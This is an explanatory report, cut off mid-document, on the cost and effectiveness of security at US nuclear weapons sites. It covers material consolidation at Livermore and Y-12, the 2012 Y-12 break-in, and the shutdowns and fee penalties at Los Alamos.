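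DOE can reasonably consider cost, since it cannot guard every site against every conceivable attack and money spent on guards at one site is not available for another. The dispute is over whether cost should influence the assumed threat or only the decision about how to respond to it. If DOE assumes an attacker as strong as the intelligence suggests and cannot afford to stop it, the assessment shows a high risk, which a named senior official must either fix or accept. If it assumes a weaker attacker to fit the budget, the same guards and fences can earn a low-risk rating, and no official has to accept the risk. Some DOE officials and a Pentagon official objected to this in 2003, arguing that the department should not adjust the number of terrorists according to the target.

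When DOE replaced the 2004 standard in 2005, sites that had been well short of it immediately came closer to meeting the new one without hiring more guards. DOE could have had a sound reason for the change, such as better intelligence, but it has not made one public. DOE did tie the 2016 revision to a specific intelligence assessment, but the public cannot see whether the new numbers matched that assessment.

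The 2026 order makes the problem harder to avoid at sites outside NNSA, because the offices that run those sites and pay for their guards now also decide which attackers to plan for and how much risk to accept.

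## Does moving nuclear material to fewer sites save money?

A site can avoid much of the cost of preparing for the design basis threat by giving up the material that attackers would want. NNSA removed Category I and II material from Sandia in 2008 and from Livermore in 2012, and it expected to save $30m to $40m a year at Livermore. If NNSA achieved that saving, Livermore's security costs fell by about a third. But the saving depended on removing the last Category I quantity, and in 2026 NNSA decided to reverse part of the move.

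### Why the last few kilograms cost the most

Suppose a building holds 200 kg of plutonium metal and its managers ship out 195 kg. The remaining 5 kg is still above the two-kilogram threshold for Category I, so the site needs nearly the same guards as before. Shipping another 3.5 kg would lower the building to Category II and probably save more than shipping the first 195 kg did.

Moving nuclear material to fewer sites can save money because many security requirements apply to every Category I site, however much material it holds. Under the rules that GAO described in 2005, a site with three kilograms of plutonium metal, like one with three tonnes, had to have a special response team available at all times to rescue hostages and retake stolen material. The team's members had to pass a harder fitness test than most guards, and they often had armoured vehicles, light machine guns and grenade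 launchers. The site also had to hold a force-on-force exercise at least once a year, and DOE inspected it about every 18 months.

A site that keeps material in several places can still save money by closing some of them. In November 2004 DOE told Savannah River to move its Category I material from three widely separated areas into one. GAO reported that this would free more than 100 guards and could avoid over $100m in expected costs to meet that year's tougher threat standard. At the FY2026 average of about $303,000 per officer, 100 guards cost about $30m a year. But DOE also planned to put many more guards around the remaining area, so part of the gain was better protection rather than lower spending.

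In May 2005, one of DOE's two laboratories in Idaho shipped out the last Category I material it knew of, which let many of its guards move to the other laboratory nearby. A visiting DOE team then suggested that several more buildings might hold unrecognised Category I material. If so, the site would have had to keep protecting those buildings.

### Technical Area 18 and Sandia

Los Alamos used Technical Area 18, at the bottom of a canyon, for experiments that brought nuclear material close to a chain reaction. POGO reported that mock attackers regularly succeeded in stealing or "blowing up" material there, and in 2007 it said the area was the only place DOE had cleared of nuclear material. The experiments moved to Nevada.

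POGO did not estimate the cost of the move or the savings. The savings were probably modest compared with the laboratory's total security spending, because PF-4, the pit building, kept Los Alamos in Category I. The clearer benefit was that guards no longer had to defend a place where they had repeatedly lost.

Sandia gave up all its high-security material, most importantly the fuel for a research reactor. NNSA finished the removal in February 2008, seven months early, and called Sandia the first of its sites to drop below Category II. Technical Area 18 did not count as a site because it was only part of a laboratory.

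Sandia's security still costs almost as much as Livermore's, and neither laboratory now holds Category I material. Protecting a weapons laboratory's secrets, staff and buildings therefore seems to cost about $100m, even without a bomb-sized quantity of plutonium or uranium on site.

Congress had wanted to go further. An October 2006 law required DOE to plan for fewer storage sites, with the "ultimate goal" of removing Category I and II material from all the weapons laboratories by 1 March 2012. DOE's earlier plans set later dates, 2014 for Livermore and 2022 for Los Alamos, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Most sensitive nuclear material removed from Sandia* (2008).

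### Livermore, 2006 to 2012

The first plutonium left Livermore in late 2006. About a year later, NNSA moved the completion date for the removal from 2014 to 2012. The federal board that monitors safety at DOE's nuclear weapons sites reported that the main motive was to cut security costs, but that the smaller inventory also reduced the danger to the public from an accident (DNFSB 2012).

Removing the plutonium was slow because staff had to process and stabilise almost every item before shipping it. Riley (2013) counted about 1,700 items in *Overview of the De-Inventory Effort at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*. Each receiving site had its own rules about the form and packaging of the material. Most of it went to Savannah River, and the rest mainly to Y-12, Los Alamos, Nevada, Idaho and Pantex. The waste from the processing stayed at Livermore, which expected to take several more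 years to repackage it for disposal.

Livermore's guard costs did not fall along with its inventory. By May 2012 it had shipped about 95% of its Category I and II material, but it still needed a full Category I guard force. To keep officers from leaving, it offered each eligible officer $50,000 over three years to stay until the end of September. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the De-Inventory of Special Nuclear Material* (2012) put the total cost of these bonuses at about $15.2m, which implies around 300 officers. NNSA then allowed another 12 months for guards to move to other work, so the full saving could not begin before October 2013. The bonuses alone equaled about half of one year's saving at the lower estimate.

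A site that is about to lose its nuclear material also has less reason to invest in defending that material. In March 2008 NNSA reported that about a quarter of Livermore's inventory had left the site. The next month DOE inspectors found serious weaknesses in the guards' ability to protect the rest, as GAO reported in 2009. NNSA could not treat those weaknesses as temporary, because the remaining plutonium was more than enough for a bomb.

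In its 2008 decision on Livermore, NNSA promised savings of about $30m a year. By the time the last shipment left, the figure had grown to about $40m, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Livermore Completes De-Inventorying Effort* (2014). The Inspector General examined the laboratory's security costs in September 2012 and did not substantiate a complaint that they were excessive. But the guards had not yet left, so he could not check the savings.

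The table estimates what Livermore would cost to guard if it had kept its Category I material, by adding the promised saving, in 2026 dollars, to the laboratory's FY2026 security budget. Consumer prices are roughly 55% higher than in 2008 and 45% higher than in 2012. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | $30m estimate (2008) | $40m estimate (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Promised yearly saving, in 2026 dollars | 46.5 | 58.0 |
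| Livermore security budget, FY2026 | 100.6 | 100.6 |
| Implied budget with Category I material | 147.1 | 158.6 |
| Saving as a share of the implied budget | 32% | 37% |

This calculation assumes that the savings occurred, so it cannot prove that they did. Los Alamos, which kept its Category I material, gets $56m a year more for security than Livermore, and this is some independent evidence of savings. But DOE gives Los Alamos nearly twice as much money overall, so part of that gap must reflect its size. The lower estimate is therefore more plausible.

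Staying below the threshold also takes work. To satisfy the roll-up rule, Livermore divided its nuclear buildings into six areas, each with its own limit. A committee that includes the material accountants checks every proposed transfer between areas and every incoming shipment. If a transfer would break a limit, someone has to process or move other material first.

### A smaller target at Y-12

Y-12 processes bomb-grade uranium, so it cannot give up Category I material. NNSA has instead tried to shrink the area that needs the heaviest protection. It built a single fortified storage building, the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility, to replace storage scattered among older buildings. It later began Project 17-D-710 to redraw the high-security perimeter around a smaller part of the plant.

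Y-12's security budget fell in FY2026 because the project's construction money ended after FY2025. Excluding that money, the budget rose from about $212m to $219.4m. A smaller perimeter may have held down the increase, but it has not yet led to a visible cut.

Much of the remaining gain will not come until the Uranium Processing Facility opens. Until then, workers must keep processing uranium in Building 9212, which NNSA acknowledges does not meet modern security standards. NNSA now expects to complete the new plant in January 2032 for $10.35bn. Guard savings alone would not justify that sum, and NNSA also cites safety and efficiency as reasons to build the plant.

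### POGO's estimate and NNSA's answer

POGO made the most ambitious case for consolidation, estimating that DOE could save $3bn by halving the number of sites with weapons material. Most of the savings would have come from avoiding upgrades that the closed sites would otherwise need to meet tougher threat standards, so the estimate depended on DOE paying for those upgrades if the sites stayed open. When DOE lowered the standard in November 2005, it also reduced what it could save by closing sites. POGO's criticism of that decision was stronger, because emails showed that officials had ignored staff who suggested moving material instead.

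NNSA and POGO agreed that weapons material should be kept at fewer sites, but disagreed about how quickly to move it. NNSA (2008) announced in January 2008 that there was too much weapons material at too many sites. That March, POGO estimated that leaving the material at Livermore until 2012 would cost an unnecessary $160m. That is $40m a year over four years, the same as NNSA's later estimate of the annual saving.

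POGO also complained that DOE had abandoned Congress's 2012 date, but in December 2007 NNSA had restored 2012 as its target. Riley's account supports NNSA's view of what was practical, since even the 2012 date stretched the laboratory's capacity. It does not explain why the first shipment did not leave until late 2006, five years after the September 2001 attacks.

DOE was also slow to move material out of Hanford, and the delay was expensive. It had planned to send most of the site's special nuclear material to Savannah River by the end of FY2006, but postponed the shipments in February 2005. The convoys were limited in what they could carry, and Savannah River could not store some of the material in its existing form or permanently dispose of it. GAO estimated that protecting the material at Hanford against the new threat standard cost about $85m a year.

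### What consolidation costs elsewhere

Moving nuclear material by road exposes it to attack outside a laboratory's fences. The convoys have a clean record, but the exposure can recur because researchers may need regular deliveries after a laboratory gives up its own stock. The estimated radiation risk from routine shipments is small. For Livermore's planned 938 shipments of radioactive material and waste a year, NNSA expects 0.018 cancer deaths a year among people along the routes, or about one every 55 years. That estimate doesn't include the risk of an attack on a convoy.

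Some costs also move to another site or another office. At Idaho, many of the guards transferred to the neighbouring laboratory. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, two DOE offices could not agree on who should pay the higher security costs while one of them diluted its uranium to make it useless for weapons. The extra guarding cost at Savannah River was probably small, because the site already needed Category I protection. A receiving site still has to build or find storage, and the money may come from a budget that gets none of the savings.

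The change made work less convenient for Livermore's scientists. They still needed larger quantities of plutonium for work such as checking ageing pits and training people to respond to nuclear emergencies, so the laboratory set up equipment at Los Alamos, Nevada and Idaho and trained its staff to work there. Riley reported that the arrangement was running successfully ten months after the change, but he worked for Livermore, and ten months was too short to show whether research had slowed.

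Concentrating the work also leaves fewer alternatives if a building has to close. By 2024 NNSA had concluded that no site in the weapons complex had enough capacity for the Category II plutonium research it wanted. NNSA estimates that building a new plutonium facility could take decades, while restoring Category II work at Livermore would take about five years. It therefore rejected every option except returning to the old Livermore building. In 2008 NNSA had counted the yearly savings on guards, but the value of keeping a spare plutonium building is much harder to put in a budget.

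### The return of plutonium work

Production plans have also ended any near-term prospect of clearing Los Alamos of nuclear material. NNSA wants to be able to make 80 pits a year as close to 2030 as possible, with Los Alamos and a new plant at Savannah River sharing the work. If clearing Los Alamos saved as much as NNSA promised at Livermore, it would save roughly $45m to $60m a year in 2026 dollars. Two factories cost more to protect than one, but production could continue if either had to stop.

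Under the 2026 decision, Livermore will bring back some of the equipment that NNSA no longer needed after 2012. The laboratory will build new fences, concrete walls, lighting towers and vehicle gates, convert space into a second alarm station, and reopen a live-fire training building for its guards. Plutonium shipments will rise from 22 to 40 a year.

Researchers at Livermore will be able to use up to 2 kg of plutonium metal in a work area instead of 400 grams, according to DanvilleSanRamon, a local news outlet. NNSA chose Category II, so the lab avoids the full cost of a Category I site.

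NNSA listed cost among the factors in its decision but gave no figure. The 245 additional staff include scientists and waste handlers as well as guards, and NNSA has not published the split. If half of them were guards, they would cost about $37m a year at the current average cost per officer, which would cancel most of the saving Livermore was supposed to make by giving up its plutonium. Fifty guards would cost about $15m a year.

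Opponents object to how NNSA handled the environmental review as well as to the plutonium itself. Tri-Valley CAREs (2026), a group near Livermore that campaigns against nuclear weapons work, points out that NNSA had promised in its previous environmental review that the laboratory would need no additional plutonium for 15 years. NNSA says it identified the need late in that review, after public comments had closed in May 2023, and did not yet know enough to analyse it, so it completed the review that November without including the project. NNSA later dropped its plan to publish a draft of the new review for public comment and sent it only to federal and state agencies.

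## What did the 2012 break-in at Y-12 change?

Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three unarmed peace activists cut through the fences around Y-12's fortified uranium storage building and reached its outer wall. Because of the break-in, the plant's contractor lost a fifth of its possible fee for the year and the guard company lost its contract. NNSA also reversed part of an experiment in lighter federal oversight. But it budgeted less for physical security in each of the next two years than in the year of the break-in.

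### What happened on 28 July

The activists were Megan Rice, an 82-year-old Catholic nun, and two Army veterans, Michael Walli and Greg Boertje-Obed. Fences, sensors and cameras surrounded the storage building. A sensor was supposed to raise an alarm, a guard was supposed to use a camera to find the cause, and an officer was supposed to go to the spot if necessary. Only the first of these steps worked that night, and only partly, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012).

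An officer at a post inside the building, beside the point of entry, checked the area with a camera that could pan and zoom. NNSA's rules allowed guards to use such cameras for this purpose only if they were locked in one position, because an intruder can see where a moving camera points and stay out of its view. The camera showed the activists, two of whom were inside the first fence and cutting the next, but the officer missed them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking out of the gun port or window. Others heard hammering on the wall and assumed it was maintenance work. They said crews often turned up at night without warning, although managers said the guard company helped approve such work.

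The activists hit a corner of the building with small hammers, splashed it with human blood, painted slogans, hung banners and sang hymns. The first officer to arrive stayed in his car to take a phone call from a supervisor, and he noticed the activists only when they walked over to surrender. They offered him bread, according to the appeal ruling in *United States v. Walli* (FindLaw). He did not draw his weapon and let them wander about and take things out of their backpacks until a supervisor arrived and secured the scene.

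The break-in caused about $8,000 in damage. The activists never got inside the building, so nobody learned whether it would have kept out a better-equipped group.

### Why the defences failed

A fixed camera covering the place where the activists entered had been out of service for about six months. A second security feature, which the Inspector General did not name, was not working either. It would probably have revealed the activists as soon as they crossed the first fence. Nobody knew how long it had been out of service, because staff had tested only whether it was sending a signal.

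Y-12 could leave a camera broken for months because of how it ranked its equipment. DOE required repairs to "critical" security equipment to start within 24 hours. Pantex counted its cameras as critical, but Y-12 put its own in a lower category. Y-12 reclassified them within a day of the break-in.

Y-12 was also partway through an $85m Security Improvement Program, which included a switch to Argus, the alarm system that NNSA is now replacing. The same technicians had to install the new equipment and repair the old, and the repair backlog grew. Argus was so unreliable that it "significantly contributed" to the break-in, according to NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* on B&W Y-12, the company that ran the plant. Until August 2012, NNSA could not readily get figures on how many alarms were false.

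When a device failed, Y-12 relied on what DOE calls compensatory measures, such as sending an officer to look whenever an alarm went off. That can work for one camera for a few days, but it works badly when many devices are out and false alarms are common, because officers come to expect every alarm to be false. A senior NNSA security official told the Inspector General's staff that this may have made the guards complacent. Guards often discovered that equipment was broken only when they tried to use it. Managers received a daily list of faults but never assessed their combined effect.

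Two contractors also split responsibility for security. B&W Y-12 ran the cameras and alarms, and WSI Oak Ridge supplied the guards under its own contract with NNSA. WSI raised many concerns about the new equipment and sometimes advised delaying it. B&W's project manager labeled many of these concerns "enhancements" and put them off.

Headquarters heard little of this. NNSA's local office sent it quarterly reports based on the contractors' self-assessments, and senior officials considered Y-12 one of their better sites. In May 2012, DOE reviewers found that Y-12 had a high probability of detecting intruders, but they had examined only the alarm system.

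The guards had also done well in exercises against the official terrorist threat, as NNSA noted even in its evaluation after the break-in. But mock attacks are a poor guide to whether an officer will look out of the window on an ordinary night. There was also reason to doubt the scores. In 2004 the Inspector General reported that two people in the Y-12 guard force had seen the computer simulations for a test in advance. The Inspector General had also received information about similar abuses at Oak Ridge going back to the mid-1980s. During the inspection that followed the break-in, an inspector found a guard test in a WSI official's patrol car the day before officers were due to take it, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General, and DOE had to rewrite the test.

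### The cuts before the break-in

NNSA had been trying to spend less on security. Its physical security budget fell 7%, or roughly 12% after inflation, from a peak of $728.0m in FY2008 to $680.3m in FY2012. In 2009 the agency began a Zero-Based Security Review, named after zero-based budgeting, in which managers justify all their spending afresh instead of adjusting last year's figure.

As part of the review, teams of officials and contractors examined six sites in 2011 and 2012. They looked for guard posts, patrols and other measures that went beyond DOE's requirements, mainly those not directly protecting Category I material. They identified about $53m in possible savings, or 8% of the FY2012 budget. GAO found that sites did not make all the cuts and that NNSA had little data on the results. Los Alamos reported saving nearly $700,000 in FY2013, but part of that saving was lost when another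 NNSA programme decided to pay for a guard post that the laboratory had agreed to close.

Some related reforms had larger estimated benefits. Livermore estimated that letting staff leave secret documents unattended in locked areas during the workday saved working time worth $16.2m to $65.2m a year. The estimated productivity gain was not money that NNSA could spend elsewhere, and the wide range suggests that the estimate was uncertain.

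In December 2011 NNSA told Y-12 to plan for a smaller security budget. Headquarters officials attributed the reduction mainly to new technology and changes in the area that the site had to protect. WSI, the guard contractor, stopped nightly interior patrols, reduced roving patrols and announced plans to cut 70 people. The local news site Oak Ridge Today reported a plan to cut up to 34 guard positions at Y-12. The figure of 70 may include other Oak Ridge sites that WSI guarded. Also in December 2011, NNSA's security chief told Y-12 to stop working towards full compliance with the 2008 threat standard, because he expected DOE to replace it with an easier one.

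An earlier decision may have mattered more. NNSA had planned an extra barrier to slow intruders around the storage building but dropped it before finishing construction in 2008. Some officials told the Inspector General that NNSA dropped it because of the budget, while another said the building's own features made it unnecessary. The Inspector General thought barriers like those elsewhere at Y-12 would have delayed the activists and might have stopped them.

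The Energy Department's inspector general did not conclude that cuts had caused the break-in. He reported the contractors' complaints about money and recommended that NNSA check whether security funding was sufficient. Many of the failures, such as not looking out of a window or giving a broken camera the wrong repair priority, would have cost little to prevent. The clearest link to money is the shortage of technicians, who could not keep up with both repairs and the upgrade.

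The case against lighter oversight is stronger. From 2010, DOE scaled back its independent inspections and NNSA relied more on contractors to check themselves, an approach known as "hands-off, eyes-on". NNSA also replaced some DOE security rules with its own, which gave contractors more authority to accept risks. In March 2012, federal officials watched B&W Y-12 inspect itself and concluded that its method of testing some motion sensors broke the rules. Other NNSA officials at the plant decided this was not a vulnerability. Federal officials also told the Inspector General that they could not make the contractor repair equipment if it had identified the fault and put a compensatory measure in place. GAO judged that parts of this approach had probably contributed to the break-in.

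The reforms cannot fully explain the problems at Y-12, because the other sites went through them too. A DOE review after the break-in found that the problems were not widespread. Some sites had resisted the riskier changes. Los Alamos turned down five of 24 recommendations, partly because they would probably have increased its security risks, and Sandia did not let staff leave secret documents unattended for long periods.

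In March 2013, the leader of a task force that NNSA set up after the break-in told a House subcommittee that the agency's leaders had let a culture develop that emphasised containing costs "to the detriment" of security.

### What the response cost

Y-12 shut down for 15 days after the break-in. In its evaluation for the year, NNSA put the cost of catching up on warhead work delayed by the shutdown and an unrelated safety problem at about $2.8m.

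*Security breach costs B&W Y-12 $12.2 million* (Huotari, 2013) reports that B&W Y-12 earned $35.9m of a possible $60.9m in fees for FY2012. The break-in accounted for about half of the $25m shortfall. Much of the rest was probably due to the design of the Uranium Processing Facility, which turned out to be too small for its equipment.

Huotari (2013) reported in *Y-12 evaluation* that, after the break-in, NNSA withheld all of the contractor's fee tied to security and deducted another $10m for poor management. The security fee was only about $2m, or 3% to 4% of what the contractor could earn. Without the extra deduction, the contractor would have lost very little for what NNSA called a "complete failure" of the security system and the guards' response.

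Soon after the break-in, NNSA transferred the contract of WSI, the guard company, to B&W Y-12. On 10 August, it gave B&W 30 days to explain why it should keep its own contract. B&W sent WSI a similar notice the next day, according to Oak Ridge Today's *B&W Y-12 notifies WSI Oak Ridge of possible contract termination* (2012). B&W later dismissed WSI at NNSA's request. By the end of October, B&W had taken over the guard force and hired 560 WSI employees, according to Huotari's *Y-12 guard transition complete* (2012). The guards therefore remained largely the same. ExchangeMonitor's *After Firing WSI, B&W Y-12 to Begin Absorbing Pro Force Work Today* reported that active guards could keep their wages and benefits.

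NNSA was also about to choose a single contractor to run both Y-12 and Pantex. After the break-in, it added Y-12's guard force to the contract and gave bidders 30 days to revise their proposals, according to Oak Ridge Today's *Security breach given due consideration in Y-12, Pantex award* (2013). Consolidated Nuclear Security won the contract in January 2013. This put one company in charge of both guards and equipment, but NNSA did not require this everywhere, and the Nevada site still had a separate guard contractor in 2014.

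B&W Y-12's security troubles continued while it still ran the plant. NNSA cut the company's FY2014 fee for numerous security problems and later proposed a $240,000 penalty for mishandling classified information (NNSA, 2016).

NNSA's physical security budget fell to $643.3m in FY2013, 5% less than in FY2012, the year of the break-in. Automatic cuts across the federal government in FY2013 probably explain part of the fall. The budget rose to $665.0m in FY2014, still 2% below FY2012 before adjusting for inflation.

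Y-12's own security spending has barely changed in real terms since FY2012. The plant planned to spend about $150m that year, roughly $218m in 2026 dollars, and received $219.4m in FY2026. The two figures may not cover exactly the same costs, but they show no sign of a lasting increase.

Most of what Y-12 gained after the break-in was work that was already due or spending that NNSA had been about to cut:

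- Y-12 replaced cameras and sensors that it should have repaired earlier, and it stocked enough spare parts. One repaired camera failed again within days.
- The $85m upgrade had begun before the break-in. Y-12 later spent more than $50m on its physical security system without meeting NNSA's requirement for a comprehensive way to manage its security and access controls, according to an Inspector General's report that POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* quotes.
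- The new barriers around the storage building served the same purpose as the one that NNSA had dropped by 2008.
- NNSA cancelled the planned guard cuts. At the FY2026 average cost per officer, adjusted to 2012 prices, keeping 34 to 70 people would cost about $7m to $15m a year, but this was money that NNSA was already spending.

The extra patrols after the break-in were new, but they were temporary.

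### Oversight and the missing plan

NNSA began to withdraw its own security rules and restore DOE's, but by March 2014 the sites were still at different stages of the change. DOE also stopped work on the easier threat standard. With some adjustments, contractors continued to inspect themselves while federal officials watched.

NNSA reorganised its headquarters security office twice in less than a year. Under the first plan, which took effect in July 2013, one office ran the security programme and another inspected the sites. The next acting administrator reversed that plan, and by February 2014 NNSA again had a single security office, which had stopped the new inspections. The agency had also lost its administrator and security chief, and several officials filled in.

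The task force had told NNSA to start with a "road map" setting out its security goals, how it would reach them and how it would monitor progress. In May 2014 GAO reported that NNSA had made all these changes without one. Some NNSA officials described the period as "chaotic" or "dysfunctional". GAO warned that NNSA risked another short-lived response to problems that auditors had been reporting for more than a decade. NNSA agreed and promised a road map by the end of 2014.

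Congress also wanted a named official to answer for security. According to GAO, the 2014 defence act required the Energy Secretary to report on sites holding key quantities of special nuclear material and certify that they met DOE's security standards. Michael Turner, the Ohio Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on nuclear forces in 2012, had proposed a more drastic bill that would have had the military guard NNSA's sites.

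### The prosecutions

Prosecutors first charged the activists with trespassing, a misdemeanour, and with damaging government property. When the three refused to plead guilty, prosecutors replaced the trespassing charge with one under the Sabotage Act, which carries up to 20 years in prison. A jury convicted them on both counts in 2013. In February 2014 a judge sentenced Walli and Boertje-Obed to 62 months and Rice to 35.

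On 8 May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled by two votes to one that the government had not proved the activists intended to interfere with the national defence, as the sabotage charge required. Judge Raymond Kethledge defined the national defence as the country's capacity to wage war or defend against attack, so a cut fence or a delayed shipment was not enough. The government did not claim that the 15-day shutdown had affected the size or effectiveness of the nuclear arsenal. It argued that the activists had diverted the guards, and Kethledge replied that "responding to intrusions is what guards do". He accepted that the activists hoped for disarmament, but he treated this as their motive and protest as their immediate intention.

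Judge Danny Boggs dissented. He argued that the law sets no minimum amount of interference, and that a reasonable jury could believe the activists when they said they wanted to stop work at Y-12.

The court upheld the convictions for damaging property and ordered new sentences, noting that the recommended sentencing range would probably be well below the time the three had already served. It also rejected a complaint about the prosecutor's closing argument. The defence had told the jury that the break-in helped Y-12 by leading to better security, and the prosecutor had answered that the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to better airport security too.

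## Have shutdowns and fee penalties improved security at Los Alamos?

Shutdowns and penalties at Los Alamos have usually led to repairs, but it is much less clear that they made secrets safer for long, partly because the main public measure of success is the number of incidents that staff report. The government had been using such penalties there for years before the 2012 break-in at Y-12, after which that plant's operator lost a fifth of its possible fee. Between 2000 and 2007 it rewrote the Los Alamos contract, cut the operator's fee, fined the operator and opened the contract to other bidders. In 2004 the laboratory's director stopped nearly all work for weeks.

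### What the government can do to a contractor

- **Cut the fee.** NNSA sets the award fee by grading each contractor every year.
- **Impose a civil penalty.** For breaches of the rules on classified information, DOE investigates, sends a preliminary notice and considers the contractor's reply before it issues a final notice. The contractor then has 30 days to pay or challenge it.
- **Issue a compliance order.** The Energy Secretary can order particular fixes by a deadline and fine a contractor that misses it.
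- **Replace the operator.** DOE can open the contract to other bidders when it expires.
- **Stop work.** The government or the contractor can halt operations until both are satisfied that it is safe to restart.

The government pays most of the cost of a shutdown because it reimburses the contractor for reasonable expenses, including the wages of people who cannot do their normal work.

### The missing hard drives, 2000

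On 7 May 2000, as a forest fire approached Los Alamos, members of the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, which finds and disables terrorist nuclear devices, were gathering their equipment. They noticed that two hard drives, each about the size of a deck of cards, were missing from a vault. The unencrypted data on them could have helped a hostile group or state design a weapon.

The rules gave staff eight hours to report the loss of the hard drives, but the laboratory's director did not hear of it until 1 June. On 16 June the drives were found behind a photocopier. Investigators had already searched the room repeatedly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier*.

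Richardson asked two former members of Congress to review the case. Baker and Hamilton (2000), in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*, could not establish who had moved the drives or why, and thought the drives might have been missing since January. They found that some DOE officials thought the laboratory was responsible for security, while the laboratory's managers thought DOE was. The contract gave the duty to the University of California, which had run Los Alamos since 1943, but a former chairman of the university's own advisory committee on the laboratories did not know this.

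Richardson called the university's management of security "unacceptable" and ordered a new contract, but DOE kept the university as contractor. In January 2001 DOE extended the university's contract by three years, to September 2005, according to DOE's *Energy Department And University of California Extend Management Contracts For Defense Labs* (2001). In return, the university had to appoint a vice president for the laboratories and bring in outside security experts. New clauses let DOE take back all or part of the fee after a serious safety or security failure, and let NNSA's administrator, with the secretary's approval, order the removal of the laboratory's top manager.

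The university disciplined some staff but fired nobody, according to CBS News' *Los Alamos Scientists Disciplined*. William Broad of The New York Times wrote that the proposed punishments reached as high as the director because of the three-week delay in reporting.

The technical fixes came faster. On 19 June, three days after the drives reappeared, Richardson ordered the weapons laboratories to encrypt certain media and tighten access to vaults. But in December 2003 Los Alamos could not account for ten classified disks and halted some computer work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*. Officials thought staff had destroyed the disks without recording it.

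### The 2004 shutdown

On 7 July 2004 staff reported two more classified disks missing. They belonged in a small hallway safe near a soft-drink machine. Eleven people had the combination, and the custodian could not see the safe from their post, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Procedures at Los Alamos Questioned*. A week later a laser partly blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. On 16 July the director, Peter Nanos, suspended all but critical work.

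The missing disks had never existed. Staff had entered inventory numbers for two disks that were never made, and the employees responsible later falsified the records to cover up the error. Fox News' *Missing Disks That Caused Los Alamos Scare Never Existed* reports that a separate FBI investigation supported this finding. By mid-August, the press was reporting that the disks had never existed, but the shutdown had already become a review of the whole laboratory.

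According to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), managers restarted the laboratory's work by dividing it into 384 activities and classifying each by risk. Almost all of the 341 low-risk activities had resumed by mid-August 2004, the 25 moderate-risk ones by November, and nearly all of the 18 most hazardous by February 2005. A few dangerous operations that had continued under special oversight did not return to normal until May. Reviewers identified more than 3,400 safety and security problems, 430 of which had to be fixed before work could restart.

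The most useful security fix was reducing the number of classified items that could be lost. After the 2003 case, Los Alamos had cut its stock of classified disks and removable drives from more than 80,000 to about 35,000 by moving data onto secure networks. During the shutdown, it destroyed another 15,000 and put the remaining 20,000 in 20 central libraries run by security specialists.

#### Why the cost estimates differ by a factor of three

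The laboratory put the cost of the shutdown at $121m, and NNSA put it at no more than $370m. Its total operating costs in FY2004 were about $2bn, so the shutdown consumed between 6% and 18% of a year's spending. In millions of dollars:

| Cost | Laboratory's estimate | NNSA's upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Labour on research programmes | 74 | 196 |
| Support, such as administration | 23 | 154 |
| Materials, subcontractors and other costs | 24 | 20 |
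| Total | 121 | 370 |

The laboratory did not give the shutdown its own accounting codes until January 2005, so neither figure comes from timesheets. It instead estimated what share of each unit's work fell into each risk level, and stopped counting each level once work at that level resumed. NNSA could not verify those percentages, so it counted a whole unit as idle until its last activity restarted.

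GAO illustrates this with a unit that costs $10,000 a day and spends 40% of its time on low-risk work, 50% on moderate-risk work and 10% on high-risk work. Suppose the three kinds of work restart after 30, 90 and 180 days, which are invented figures.

- Laboratory's method: 30 days × $10,000, plus 60 days × $6,000, plus 90 days × $1,000 = $750,000
- NNSA's method: 180 days × $10,000 = $1,800,000

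The two sides also treated overhead differently. The laboratory stopped counting support staff once they returned to work, even if the programmes they supported were still idle. GAO calculated that including them would have raised the laboratory's figure to about $155m. That explains only $34m of the $249m gap, so most of the difference comes from NNSA's all-or-nothing rule, which NNSA admitted overstated the cost.

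The cost was probably closer to $155m than to $370m, since most low-risk work stopped for only about a month. But scientists who could not run experiments wrote papers and caught up on old tasks, and the laboratory counted that as normal work even when it was a poor substitute for the experiments. Neither estimate covers repairs after the restart or the later cost of delays. Other DOE sites also stopped using classified removable media that July until they had counted them, which they reported cost $13.2m.

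#### The work that waited

The shutdown affected warhead programmes most, because they depend on the most hazardous experiments. Los Alamos finished a design review for the Navy's W76 warhead three months late. Repairs to an X-ray machine that photographs mock warheads as they implode slipped by six months. The shutdown also delayed work at other sites. Sandia could not build 300 neutron generators, which help to start a nuclear explosion, because Los Alamos makes one of their parts. Livermore expected to finish checking detonators for another warhead about a year late.

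Some of the losses had little to do with weapons. NNSA estimated that delays to a plant for disposing of surplus plutonium cost $14m. Los Alamos also cancelled a training course for international nuclear inspectors, some of whom went into the field without it.

Laboratory and NNSA managers told GAO that almost all programmes had caught up by the end of FY2005 and that only one major weapons delivery date had changed. The programmes caught up partly by dropping less important tests and giving scientists less time to study results. The managers had an interest in reporting a full recovery, but GAO also checked schedules with the Defense Department, the laboratory's main customer.

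#### Who paid

For FY2004 the university could earn a fixed fee of $3.5m and up to $5.2m more for performance. NNSA (2005) rated its operations unsatisfactory, which cost it $2.1m, and took away just over $3m more. It called this the largest fee reduction ever imposed on a national laboratory. The university received $2.9m of a possible $8.7m. (The remaining $0.7m or so of the shortfall presumably reflects a rating of "good" rather than "outstanding" for its scientific work.)

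NNSA also said it intended to refuse $14.3m of the university's shutdown costs, including $8m in wages for the first two days. The two sides were still negotiating in November 2005.

| | Amount | Share of $121m | Share of $370m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee withheld | $5.1m | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| Costs NNSA wanted to refuse | $14.3m | 11.8% | 3.9% |
| Both | $19.4m | 16.0% | 5.2% |

Even if NNSA had won the whole dispute, taxpayers would have paid at least 84% of the shutdown's cost. Joe Barton, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supported the shutdown but objected to taxpayers paying most of the bill. GAO thought NNSA's decision to reimburse most of the cost was reasonable, since the contract allowed shutdowns for serious safety and security concerns and NNSA officials had joined in every key decision. Another argument for reimbursement is that a contractor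 that had to pay for every idle day would hesitate to stop dangerous work.

### A drug raid and a new operator

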